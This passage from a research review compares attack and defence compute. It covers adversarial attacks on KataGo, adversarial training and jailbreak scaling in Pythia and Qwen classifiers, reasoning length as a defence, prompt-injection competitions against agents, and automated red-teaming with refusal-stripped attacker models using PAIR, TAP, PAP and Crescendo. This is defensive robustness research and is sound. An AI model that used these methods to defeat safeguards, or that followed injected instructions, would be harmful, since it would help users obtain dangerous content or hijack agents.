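| Gift | about 1,700 | 1,865 | 5% | 6% |
| Retrained cyclic (December 2023) | 1,098 | 4,476 | 3% | 13% |
| Big cyclic | 293 | 3,671 | 0.7% | 9% |
| Final iterated | 1,005 | 7,337 | 4% | 26% |
| Atari | 1,237 | 1,401 | 4% | 5% |
| Passing | 211 | 2,434 | 0.7% | 9% |
| Retrained cyclic (transformer) | 409 | 2,632 | 73% | 467% |

Both ways of counting are reasonable, but they apply to different attackers. Someone starting from nothing would need roughly the total compute, while someone who already has a working adversary needs only enough for the further training. For the big cyclic attack, the total was 3,671 GPU-days and the further training was 293. The transformer's figures are high mainly because its own training took only 563 GPU-days, so they don't show that it was especially hard to attack.

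The 26 percent for the final iterated adversary is hard to interpret because the adversary's total and the victim's total include some of the same compute. The victim's total of 28,296 GPU-days consists of 21,681 for the original KataGo network, 282 for the nine rounds of defensive training, 2,223 for the original adversary and about 4,110 for the eight adversaries that followed. The last adversary's total also includes those earlier adversaries. It is fair to count them in the victim's total, because the defence couldn't have happened without them. But most of the victim's total was spent learning to play Go, so we can't tell from the 26 percent whether attacking took less compute than defending.

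The records of the individual rounds are more useful for that.

| Round | Training KataGo (GPU-days) | Training the adversary (GPU-days) | Most visits KataGo used in the adversary's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
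| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. This ratio favours the defender if someone else finds the attacks and reveals them. But a developer who wants to fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them has to use compute both to find the attacks and to train against them.

Attacks also appear to have become harder to find. In round one, the adversary would have needed an estimated 238 GPU-days to progress to facing KataGo at 1,024 visits, assuming better training settings than the researchers used. The actual run took 703. In round nine, the adversary needed 1,005 GPU-days to get through training at 512 visits. The comparison is rough, because the researchers demanded a higher win rate in the later stages of round nine. They also think a better curriculum would have saved about 420 GPU-days in round four.

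Whether the attacker needed less compute than the defender depends on how much search the defended program uses. Excluding the compute used to learn Go, the nine-round defence took about 6,600 GPU-days, including training the adversaries. At 512 visits, the atari adversary beat the defended program after 1,401 GPU-days, about a fifth as much. At 4,096 visits, the only adversary known to win more than half its games against the program took 7,337 GPU-days in total, slightly more than the defence. That adversary was the defender's own, so an outsider would have had to repeat the whole series of training rounds or find a quicker route. A quicker route may exist, since the researchers trained only two adversaries outside the series.

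For KataGo's official training, the balance looks worse for the defender, although it can only be estimated. KataGo trained for about 18,400 GPU-days between the last network trained without cyclic positions and the May 2024 network. If 0.3 percent of that went on games starting from cyclic positions, the defence took about 55 GPU-days, plus the work of finding and writing the positions. The big cyclic attack took 293 GPU-days, about five times as much, but it brought the attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits back up to 75 percent after KataGo had trained on cyclic positions for more than a year.

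The compute figures don't include the researchers' own work. For example, the gift adversary learned during training to prolong games until they reached the move limit, and at one point 59 percent of games ended up there. The researchers had to change the scoring twice to stop this.

### Why the repairs don't carry over

KataGo learns to stop a particular attack quickly, but it doesn't seem to learn the general lesson that a human takes from one or two examples. In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu argues that the number of different ring fights is enormous. The ring may be large or small, solid or loosely connected. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and each group may have more or fewer empty points next to it. Ten independent yes-or-no features would produce 1,024 combinations.

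Fights in ordinary Go are just as varied as fights involving rings, but self-play produces so many examples that the network learns most of them reasonably well. Rings are rare in self-play, and what the network learns about other fights doesn't carry over to them well enough. An adversary needs only one or two of the resulting flaws. Once it finds one that works, it has little reason to look for others, so repairing that flaw can leave many more unfixed.

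Matches between programs and adversaries from different experiments fit this explanation. The final iterated adversary had never played the December 2023 network, but it won 66 percent of games against it at 256 visits and 36 percent at 4,096. Training on hand-made positions had given that network only partial protection from a ring attack it hadn't seen. Similarly, the Go expert needed more than 20 attempts to beat the network at 512 visits with the attack an adversary had developed specifically for it, but only three at 4,096 visits with the larger ring.

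Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a fully robust program, because defending against any single attack takes little compute. Collecting the attacks takes far more. At the average of about 570 GPU-days per attack in the nine-round experiment, 100 attacks would take 57,000 GPU-days, more than the entire training of the May 2024 network. They therefore recommend looking for ways to generate attacks with less compute, such as latent adversarial training, which disturbs the numbers inside the network directly, so that nobody has to find a sequence of moves that would produce the same failure.

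Their other proposals would change how the program trains or operates. Population methods such as PSRO, or DeepNash's form of regularisation, might discover ring attacks during training and remove them. No one has shown this for Go, and agents trained with PSRO on other games remained easy to exploit. Alternatively, the defender could keep updating the program while attackers probe it. The adversaries in these experiments trained against a fixed program, and a changing one would be harder to train against. However, this would only protect programs that their developers host themselves.

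### The networks released since May 2024

KataGo began releasing larger networks in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not test these because their attack software would have needed some engineering work to run them. Nobody appears to have published an adversarial test of any KataGo network released since then, so there is no direct evidence on whether two more years of training have made KataGo harder to exploit.

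In summer 2026 KataGo introduced a new transformer design. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that has adopted the design, reports significantly stronger analysis at nearly the same speed and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. The transformer in the earlier experiments was weaker than a convolutional network for the same compute, so its failures may tell us little about the new design. Earlier networks were also excellent at ordinary fights, so better reading of those fights is not evidence that the new design is safe against attacks that use circular groups. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

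## Attack and defence compute in language models of different sizes

The Go experiments tested defences on only a handful of programs, too few to show how the balance between attack and defence changes as models grow. Language models are better for studying this because developers release them in families of many sizes, trained in much the same way. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked two such families while varying model size and the compute used for attack and for defence.

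### Turning language models into classifiers

Howe and colleagues used two families of models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The ten Pythia models are weak by current standards, but they were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which makes comparisons between sizes fair. The Qwen2.5 models they used, which range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, are more capable.

The researchers turned most of the models into classifiers by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels. The resulting Pythia classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The researchers then trained each model on 20,000 examples of a task. The six tasks were spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords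 match, and picking the longer of two words. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so nobody has to decide whether a text is harmful. For a seventh task, the researchers gave harmful requests to the chat versions of Qwen2.5, and another language model judged whether the chat models had complied.

The attack success rate here is the share of examples that a model got right before the attack and wrong after it. Excluding examples the model already got wrong keeps a weak model from looking vulnerable to the attack merely because it is bad at the task.

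All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the text. The one that uses the least compute tries random strings until one works or the budget runs out. GCG, a gradient attack, uses the model's parameters to find the most promising changes to the string, then tests 128 of them at every step. BEAST builds its string one token at a time and needs only the model's outputs.

Running a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 2*ND* arithmetic operations, and training it on them takes about 6*ND*. A model ten times larger therefore takes about ten times as much compute to train on the same data, and about ten times as much to attack with the same number of steps, since each step runs the model.

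### Size alone does not reliably help

Without defensive training, larger Pythia models were often harder to attack, but not on every task. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no difference. The Qwen2.5 classifiers showed some benefit from size on film reviews and harmlessness, none on spam and no clear benefit on helpfulness.

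The refusal task was the exception, because there the Qwen2.5 chat models became more robust with every increase in size. Howe and colleagues think this is because those models had already gone through safety training, and larger models learn more from each example in that training.

The effect of attack compute was much more regular. If ρ is the success rate and κ the compute used on each example, the results roughly follow a straight line on these scales:

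log<sub>10</sub>(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = *a* · log<sub>10</sub> κ + *b*

The fraction on the left is the odds of success. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and an attack works 1 percent of the time, which is odds of 1 to 99. Using 100 times as much compute multiplies the odds by 10, which raises the success rate to about 9 percent. Another hundredfold increase raises it to about 50 percent. Under this formula, an attacker with enough compute can reach any success rate below 100 percent. Larger models often had a smaller *a*, meaning that extra compute helped the attacker less, but there were exceptions, such as BEAST on the spam task, where extra compute helped the attacker more against larger models.

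### What adversarial training achieved

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers to resist attacks. In each round, they used 200 training examples to generate attacks on the current model and added these to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data, favouring recent attacks and those the model still handled badly. New attacks became harder to find as the model improved, so they raised the number of steps in the gradient attack from 8 at the start to 64 at the end.

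On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent, and further rounds reduced it to below 5 percent for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved, whereas nine rounds of defence had made KataGo somewhat weaker. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but each round used more compute and their total compute was higher.

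How well the protection carried over depended on how different the new attack was:

| Attack used in training | Attack used in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, end of text | Gradient with twice as many steps | Protection carried over at every size |
| Gradient, end of text | BEAST, end of text | Protection carried over at every size |
| Random, end of text | Gradient, end of text | Small models improved from above 95 percent success to below 75; large ones gained less |
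| Gradient, end of text | Gradient, 90 percent of the way through | Large models kept most of their protection; small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| Gradient, end of text | Gradient, start of text | No size was reliably protected |

The last result resembles what happened in Go, where KataGo learned to stop particular ring attacks but kept losing to new ones. Moving the string from the end of a message to the beginning seems a trivial change, but the models failed to handle it even with a thousandfold increase in size. Howe and colleagues ran this test only once per model because it takes a lot of compute, but the failure was consistent across sizes.

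### The attack-defence slope

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues asked how much attack compute it takes to succeed on 2 percent of examples after different amounts of adversarial training. They plotted attack compute against defence compute with both axes on logarithmic scales. The steepness of the resulting line is the attack-defence slope. If it is *s*, then

attack compute needed = constant × (defence compute)<sup>*s*</sup>

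At a slope of 1, doubling the defence compute forces the attacker to double theirs. At a slope of 0.5, a hundredfold rise in defence compute raises the attack compute needed only tenfold, because 100<sup>0.5</sup> = 10. The model is then harder to attack in absolute terms, but the ratio of attack compute to defence compute falls to a tenth of what it was.

Every measured slope was below 1 at every model size. So for a model of fixed size, the trend claim was true in these experiments, because attacking took less compute relative to defending as both sides used more. The slopes were worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

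Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, described an earlier version of the results in a talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024). In those results, the slope appeared to be about 1, but defence took orders of magnitude more compute than attack.

However, the defender's compute protects the model on every input, while the attacker's figure is for a single input and gives a 2 percent chance of success. An attacker who doesn't mind which message gets through has to try about 50, so a success takes roughly 50 times the plotted compute. An attacker who needs one particular message to get through has to run the attack on that message for longer.

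### Could larger models give defenders the lead?

Howe and colleagues nevertheless think that defenders could win in the long run. The slope describes what happens when a developer keeps training the same model. With a larger model, the whole line shifted in the defender's favour, so the attacker needed more compute relative to the defender's. If the line keeps shifting this way as models grow, an attack on a single input will eventually take more compute than the entire defence.

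*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) provides a rough test of how defence compute scales with model size. It reanalyses existing runs for eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, using a method registered in advance. It estimates how much defence compute each model needed to keep a 128-step gradient attack from succeeding more than 10 percent of the time. On the spam task, this amount grew as model size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much defence compute. Because that model also took ten times as much compute to pretrain, defence compute fell from about 0.3 percent of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest.

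An exponent below 1 is good news for the defender here, whereas a slope below 1 is bad news. The two results are compatible because they hold different things fixed. The slope fixes the model and lets the attack get stronger. Canale's exponent fixes the attack at 128 steps and lets the model get larger. An invented formula with plausible numbers satisfies both:

attack compute needed = constant × (model size)<sup>0.7</sup> × (defence compute)<sup>0.5</sup>

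| What the developer does | Model size | Defence compute | Attack compute needed | Attack ÷ defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the same model for longer | ×1 | ×100 | ×10 | ×0.1 |
| Enlarges the model and defends against the same number of attack steps | ×10 | ×4 | ×10 | ×2.5 |
| Enlarges the model and spends the same share of compute on defence | ×10 | ×10 | ×16 | ×1.6 |
| Enlarges the model and spends far more on defence | ×10 | ×100 | ×50 | ×0.5 |

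Under this formula, growth favours the defender as long as much of it goes into making the model larger. A developer who raises the defence budget much faster than the model's size falls behind attackers, even though each increase makes the model harder to attack.

Canale's exponent also gives a rough idea of how far away the crossing point might be. In Howe and colleagues' spam experiments, a 128-step attack on one message took on the order of a millionth of the compute used to pretrain the model. Defending the 2.6-billion-parameter model took 0.03 percent of its pretraining compute, about 300 times as much as the attack. For a fixed number of steps, attack compute grows in proportion to model size, so the ratio of attack to defence compute grows as size to the power 0.40. At that rate, closing the 300-fold gap would take a model about 1.6 million times larger, with around 4,000 trillion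 parameters.

That estimate is extremely sensitive to its inputs. The 95 percent interval for the exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78, which puts the required growth between 20,000-fold and nearly 200 billion-fold. The estimate also changes if compute is counted per successful attack. At a 10 percent success rate, the attacker needs about ten messages per success, so the gap is only 30-fold and a model with about 13 trillion parameters would close it. The data support the direction that Howe and colleagues predict, but they don't show whether a developer could reach the crossing point.

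The direction of the result is also somewhat uncertain. Canale's paper is a single-author preprint about small classifiers, with two runs per size on the main task. In the original experiments, the smallest models had up to 60 rounds of training against attacks that strengthened slowly, while the largest had as few as five. This probably inflated the compute used to defend small models and made increasing model size look more helpful than it is. Among the four smallest models, which shared the same schedule, the exponent was 0.25, but with so few sizes it could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87. The compute needed for defence also seemed to rise more steeply at larger sizes, though this was not statistically significant.

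Results on other tasks were at least as favourable to the defender, with exponents of 0.35 for film reviews, 0.40 for passwords and 0.49 for word length. But when Howe and colleagues trained models only against random strings, no amount of training they tried brought the gradient attack's success rate below 10 percent at any model size, so no exponent can be calculated. The favourable trend therefore depends on the developer training against the right kind of attack.

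Better training methods could also change the relationship between attack and defence compute. Howe and colleagues point out that producing training examples with the gradient attack takes a lot of compute, and that latent adversarial training, which Tseng and colleagues also recommend for Go, might take little enough to change the slope. Developers of large models usually also add separate input and output filters, which these experiments did not include.

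### How much of the attacker's cost is the price of a query?

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures the compute needed to get chat models to comply with harmful requests. It counts every operation in the attack, including those of a separate model that judges each answer, and reports the average compute per request at which half of the requests have succeeded.

They compared the gradient attack with two that use less compute. In the rewriting attack, another language model revises the request after each refusal. The template attack disguises the request with ready-made templates chosen at random, and doesn't adjust after failed attempts. The table shows compute, in trillions of operations, and success rates within ten attempts for three Qwen2.5 chat models.

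| Model size | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Rise in compute, smallest to largest | 20-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.8-fold |

Most of the 20-fold rise comes from the model's size, not its robustness. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, and nearly all the compute in a gradient attack goes into running the target, so each step takes about 15 times as much compute. The remaining factor of roughly 1.3 comes from the extra steps the attacker needed. The larger model was somewhat harder to fool, as the fall from 99 to 73 percent confirms, but its robustness increased much less than the attack compute did.

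The split is harder to make for templates, because the compute for each attempt includes the judge, which is the same size whatever the target. Suppose running the smallest target took 13 percent of the compute for an attempt and judging the answer took the rest. A target that needed 15 times as much compute would then raise the total to 0.13 × 15 + 0.87, or about 2.8 times, even with no extra attempts. The true share is unclear, because the judge's size and typical input length imply about 30 trillion operations per attempt, more than any of the template totals. Templates still worked on 94 percent of requests to the largest model.

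An attacker can also avoid the extra compute needed to attack a large model by developing the attack on a small one. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed gradient attacks on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, a newer model 16 times its size. The attacks succeeded on 15 percent of requests within ten attempts. The success rate rose quickly and then levelled off, so using more compute on the small model probably wouldn't have brought it to 50 percent. Where a 15 percent success rate is enough, though, the target's size hardly affects how much compute the attacker needs. People who attack a commercial model over the internet pay the company per token, so their cost depends on its pricing as well as on the model's size.

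An attacker needs only enough compute for the least compute-intensive attack that works. At 7 billion parameters, the gradient attack took nearly 18 times as much compute as templates, so few attackers would choose it, and the 20-fold rise in the compute it needs gives little protection. Howe and colleagues measured their slope with a gradient attack, and the slope for attacks on chat models that need little compute could be quite different.

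Training made more difference to the template attack than size did. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy of the same size after each stage of training. Templates needed 9.2 trillion operations to succeed on half of the requests before any training as an assistant, and 52.4 trillion after the model had learned from examples of good answers. Training that rewarded preferred answers then lowered the figure to 40.9 trillion, and training that rewarded verifiably correct answers lowered it to 25.7 trillion, about half the peak.

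Safety training doesn't protect equally against every attack. Reinforcement learning for safety raised the compute that template attacks needed against Qwen3-4B from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations. The gradient attack never reached a 50 percent success rate within ten attempts against the ordinary model, but it did against the safety-trained one, after 189 trillion operations. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to training on harmful requests in natural language, which gradient-attack strings don't resemble. The compute needed to attack the safety-trained model also varied about fivefold between types of harm.

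### Evidence from the largest models

Nobody has published an attack-defence slope for a frontier model (one of the most capable available). Calculating one would require knowing how much the developer spent on defence, which companies keep private. The available measurements of attackers' effort are mostly in working hours or money.

Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, which he credits in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) to companies' investment in safeguards. Capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted. The Institute's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the change as a roughly 40-fold increase in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works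 on many kinds of request. The Institute's testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system.

A 40-fold rise in the attacker's effort would mean a slope of 1 if the companies had spent 40 times as much on defence, and a higher slope if they had spent less. The rise also occurred between model generations, so it mixes the effects of new safeguards with those of a new model. Expert time is also hard to convert into compute.

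Differences between companies suggest that size isn't the main factor. In the same talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies said that the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four frontier models under identical conditions to compare how much an attacker would have to pay to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A better-funded or more skilful attacker might still find weaknesses in those two, but a gap this wide between models of the same period must come largely from how their developers protected them.

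Prompt injection shows a similar pattern. He and Zharmagambetov (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition to hijack AI agents as they used tools, wrote code and operated computers. Capability and robustness were only weakly correlated, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable but also highly vulnerable. They also released 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model. None of these attacks worked on any of the closed models.

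### Reasoning for longer as a defence

Developers can also spend compute when a model answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, and letting them reason for longer is the closest equivalent to giving KataGo more visits. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested longer reasoning on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training for the tasks.

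In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked section of the prompt, where the attacker could write almost anything. The attacker tried to make it output 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven. In other tests, the model had to follow an unambiguous rule, or look up a fact on a web page where the attacker had inserted instructions. Stronger attacks worked more often, but at any given attack strength, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Occasionally it rose at first, probably because the model needed some reasoning to carry out the attacker's instructions.

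Zaremba and colleagues also asked 40 people to find prompts that made o1-preview break its content rules, without telling them how much the model was reasoning. They then tried each successful prompt at the other reasoning levels.

| Level of reasoning | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

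The attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. The defence did not improve across the three middle levels, and the exact numbers are uncertain because there were only 20 successful prompts per level. But doubling the work of a determined person is a modest gain compared with holding attackers to near-zero success rates, as happened in arithmetic.

Longer reasoning also did little to stop an attacking language model that rewrote harmful requests and learned from each refusal. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to ambiguous requests than to weakness in the defending model. The attacker often removed the harmful intent and asked for general information, which the rules permitted, and the automatic grader still counted the answer as a success. This is a fair objection to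 the measurement, but a company can't set these cases aside when it decides how safe its model is, because the public's requests are just as ambiguous.

Open models show the same division. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied the reasoning length of 12 models from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With longer reasoning, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35 percent of injected instructions to about 75 percent. Its prompt explicitly told it to ignore them, so reasoning gave it more opportunity to apply a clear rule. On harmful requests, longer reasoning made almost no difference, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70 percent of them throughout.

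One explanation, from Ri, Panigrahi and Arora's *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), is that a model's reasoning mostly continues a decision it has already reached. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, whether it would refuse. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the classifier rated the refused one as the likelier refusal between 84 and 95 percent of the time, depending on the model. Once a model had written a fifth of its reasoning, the outcome rarely changed, even where the text seemed to weigh both sides.

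Ri and colleagues then compared each of four open models with its reasoning switched on and off. Between 70 and 97 percent of requests had the same outcome either way. With reasoning on, three of the models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, refused both more often, so none improved on both kinds. These models have at most 20 billion parameters, so larger models with more safety training may use their reasoning better.

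Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool, though a company could watch for unusually short reasoning. Wu and colleagues examined what happens when outsiders can read the reasoning, as they can with open models. If each token has a small chance *p* of revealing something that should stay hidden, the chance of at least one leak in *L* tokens is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*L*</sup>. If *p* is one in 10,000, the chance of a leak is about 1 percent for 100 tokens and about 80 percent for 16,000.

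In tests of one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of injected instructions that left no trace in the model's reasoning fell from about 90 percent to below 20 percent as the reasoning got longer. These traces matter a great deal if the attacker wants to read a secret key, but much less if the attacker wants to change the final answer, which may still be safe. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that uses tools while it reasons can take a harmful action before it answers.

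These differences help explain why published results conflict on whether reasoning makes models safer. In one study, attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 35 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for its non-reasoning counterpart. In another, an attack on visible reasoning cut refusals from 98 percent to below 2 percent. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), which contrasts the two studies, suggests that researchers tend to find reasoning models more vulnerable when attacks target the reasoning itself, and less vulnerable when attacks are general.

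Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning costs the developer money on every request, and nearly all requests come from honest users. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, doubling the reasoning on all of them means paying for 9,999 longer answers to make one attack harder. Longer reasoning often improves ordinary answers too, so only part of this cost is for defence. A developer could reserve the extra reasoning for requests that look suspicious, but would then depend on recognising an attack before the model has reasoned about it.

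How much extra reasoning helps a model resist attacks may depend on its earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that it helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. In the paper's experiments, less robust models began to benefit when the researchers weakened the attack enough to bring the input closer to that data. If this holds more widely, developers can't replace adversarial training with longer reasoning, because models without adversarial training will benefit least from reasoning longer.

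## What changes when the attacker is itself a capable model

An attacker who fails can try the same thing again or try something better. Trying the same thing again has diminishing returns. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* cites figures from the security company Gray Swan showing that a single strong prompt injection worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases. If repeated attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100. The measured rates were 33.6 percent after ten and 63 percent after 100, probably because the model resisted in some situations however often the attacker tried.

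Succeeding in those situations takes a better attack. Language models can now write attacks themselves, which means researchers can vary the attacker's ability as well as its compute. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, did this on a large scale. (Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it.)

### More than 600 pairs of attackers and targets

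Panfilov and colleagues used 22 open models as attackers and 29 models as targets, including closed ones from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Aligned models usually refuse to help attack another model, so the researchers first trained each attacker on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove its refusals. The targets kept their safety training, and all received the same standard instruction to behave safely.

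The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in subjects from physics to law, where random guessing scores about 11 percent. Removing the attackers' refusals changed their scores by at most four percentage points. The attackers used four methods, all of which work through ordinary language.

| Method | What the attacker does | Attempts per request |
|---|---|---|
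| PAIR | Rewrites its prompt after each reply, in five separate runs | 25 |
| TAP | Writes several versions, keeps the two most promising and branches out from those | 25 |
| PAP | Tries different persuasion strategies without learning from the replies | 25 |
| Crescendo | Starts with a harmless conversation and leads it towards the request | 24 |

Each attacker worked through 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A separate model judged every answer afterwards, and a request counted as a success for the attacker if any attempt at it worked. The final result for each pair of models came from the most successful method.

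An attacker's average success rate across the targets rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. The best attacker scored about 62 percent on the test. Targets became slightly harder to break as their scores approached 62 percent, and much harder once they passed it. The researchers found a similar pattern when they repeated the PAIR attack with 50 requests about catastrophic harms, although all the attackers succeeded more often on those.

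The attacking model also scored the target's replies during each attack, so better attackers might have succeeded more often because they judged their own progress better. To test this, the researchers kept two attackers fixed and changed only the judge. Better judges picked out the most promising prompt more reliably, but the success rate over all 25 attempts hardly changed. The advantage of better attackers therefore seems to come from the prompts they write.

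### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap as

gap = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* / (1 − *t*))

where *a* and *t* are the attacker's and the target's MMLU-Pro scores, written as fractions. A positive gap means that the attacker is more able. The logarithms give more weight to improvements near the top of the scale, where each extra point is harder to gain. Going from 89 to 99 percent counts for between four and five times as much as going from 20 to 30.

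They then fit a straight line for each target, with ρ as the attack success rate:

ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = *k* · gap + *b*

Plotted as ordinary percentages, this line becomes an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0 and 100 percent. The researchers' forecasts use *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79, which they describe as the median line across the targets, excluding four that fit badly.

Suppose an attacker scores 60 percent and its target 80 percent. The two logarithms are 0.41 and 1.39, so the gap is −0.98. The right-hand side is then 1.73 × (−0.98) − 0.79 = −2.49, which corresponds to a success rate of about 8 percent. If both models scored 80 percent, the gap would be zero and the success rate about 31 percent.

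The next table uses the same curve to compare a fixed attacker facing improving targets with a fixed target facing improving attackers.

| Score of the changing model | Success of a fixed attacker (80%) against this target | Success of this attacker against a fixed target (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71% | 8% |
| 80% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% |

Human testers are the most important example of a fixed attacker. Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human tester would score 89.8 percent on MMLU-Pro. On their curve, that tester would succeed on about 11 percent of requests against a model scoring 95 percent and on less than 1 percent against a model scoring 99 percent. They conclude that testing by hand will become much less effective and developers will have to rely on automated attackers.

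A deployed model becomes easier to break as new attackers appear, even if nobody changes it. The researchers therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open model.

If these logarithms rise at the same rate for attackers and targets, the gap between them stays constant and so does the success rate. The curve therefore doesn't predict which side will gain. That depends partly on whether attackers can get models as good as the ones they are attacking. A company has a lead while attackers can use only older open models against its newest one, but it loses that lead if attackers can use the newest models too. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) reports that, for 97 percent of 70 requests, at least one of four off-the-shelf reasoning models got a maximally harmful answer from at least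 one of nine target models.

### Does ability protect the target?

The researchers could hold a target fixed and change only the attacker, so they have strong evidence that more capable attackers do better. They have much weaker evidence that a target's own capability protects it. When the target is fixed, its capability score is a constant that shifts the curve left or right, so a good fit isn't evidence that the score matters. Testing whether it does requires comparing different targets, which also differ in developer, age and safety training. Companies rarely publish how much safety training they do, so Panfilov and colleagues used general capability as a proxy for it.

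The fitted lines for individual targets suggest that a target's ability alone did little to protect it. The Qwen2.5 models range from 0.5 billion parameters, with a score of about 16 percent, to 72 billion, with a score of about 63 percent. Their lines predict that an attacker scoring 62 percent would break the smallest on about 97 percent of requests and the largest on about 94 percent. Among newer Llama models, the same attacker would succeed more often against a 70-billion-parameter model (85 percent) than against a 1-billion-parameter one (76 percent). Very small models may look safer than they are because their answers are too poor to count as harmful, but even so, there is little sign here that ability makes a target safer.

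The steep fall in success therefore comes mainly from the closed models, the only targets that clearly outscored every attacker. These models may have had better safety training as well as more ability. They also faced fewer attacks because the researchers, to save money, didn't use Crescendo or PAP on them and used TAP only with the most capable attackers. Crescendo and PAP were relatively effective against well-defended targets, so including them could have raised the success rates.

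Four early Llama models show how much a developer's choices can affect robustness. Llama 2 7B scored about 21 percent on MMLU-Pro, so the forecasting curve gives an attacker scoring 62 percent a success rate of about 91 percent against it. The line fitted to Llama 2 7B itself gives about 12 percent, though the fit is loose. The other three, two larger Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, were also much more robust than their scores would suggest. Panfilov and colleagues note that Llama 2 models tend to refuse harmless requests too, so some of this robustness made them less useful. Llama 3 8B appears to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models returned to the general trend.

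The exact percentages from the forecasting curve also deserve little confidence. The curve gives a success rate of 31 percent when attacker and target are equally capable, but the lines for the 23 other individual targets have a median of about 77 percent. The forecast for human testers has further problems. It depends on tiny differences near the top of the test, where a few badly written questions could matter as much as real ability. People, unlike these automated attackers, also learn as they go and can reuse a trick that worked on an earlier request. The UK AI Security Institute's finding that capability explained little of the variation in robustness also counts against a forecast based on capability alone.

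### General ability or specialised search

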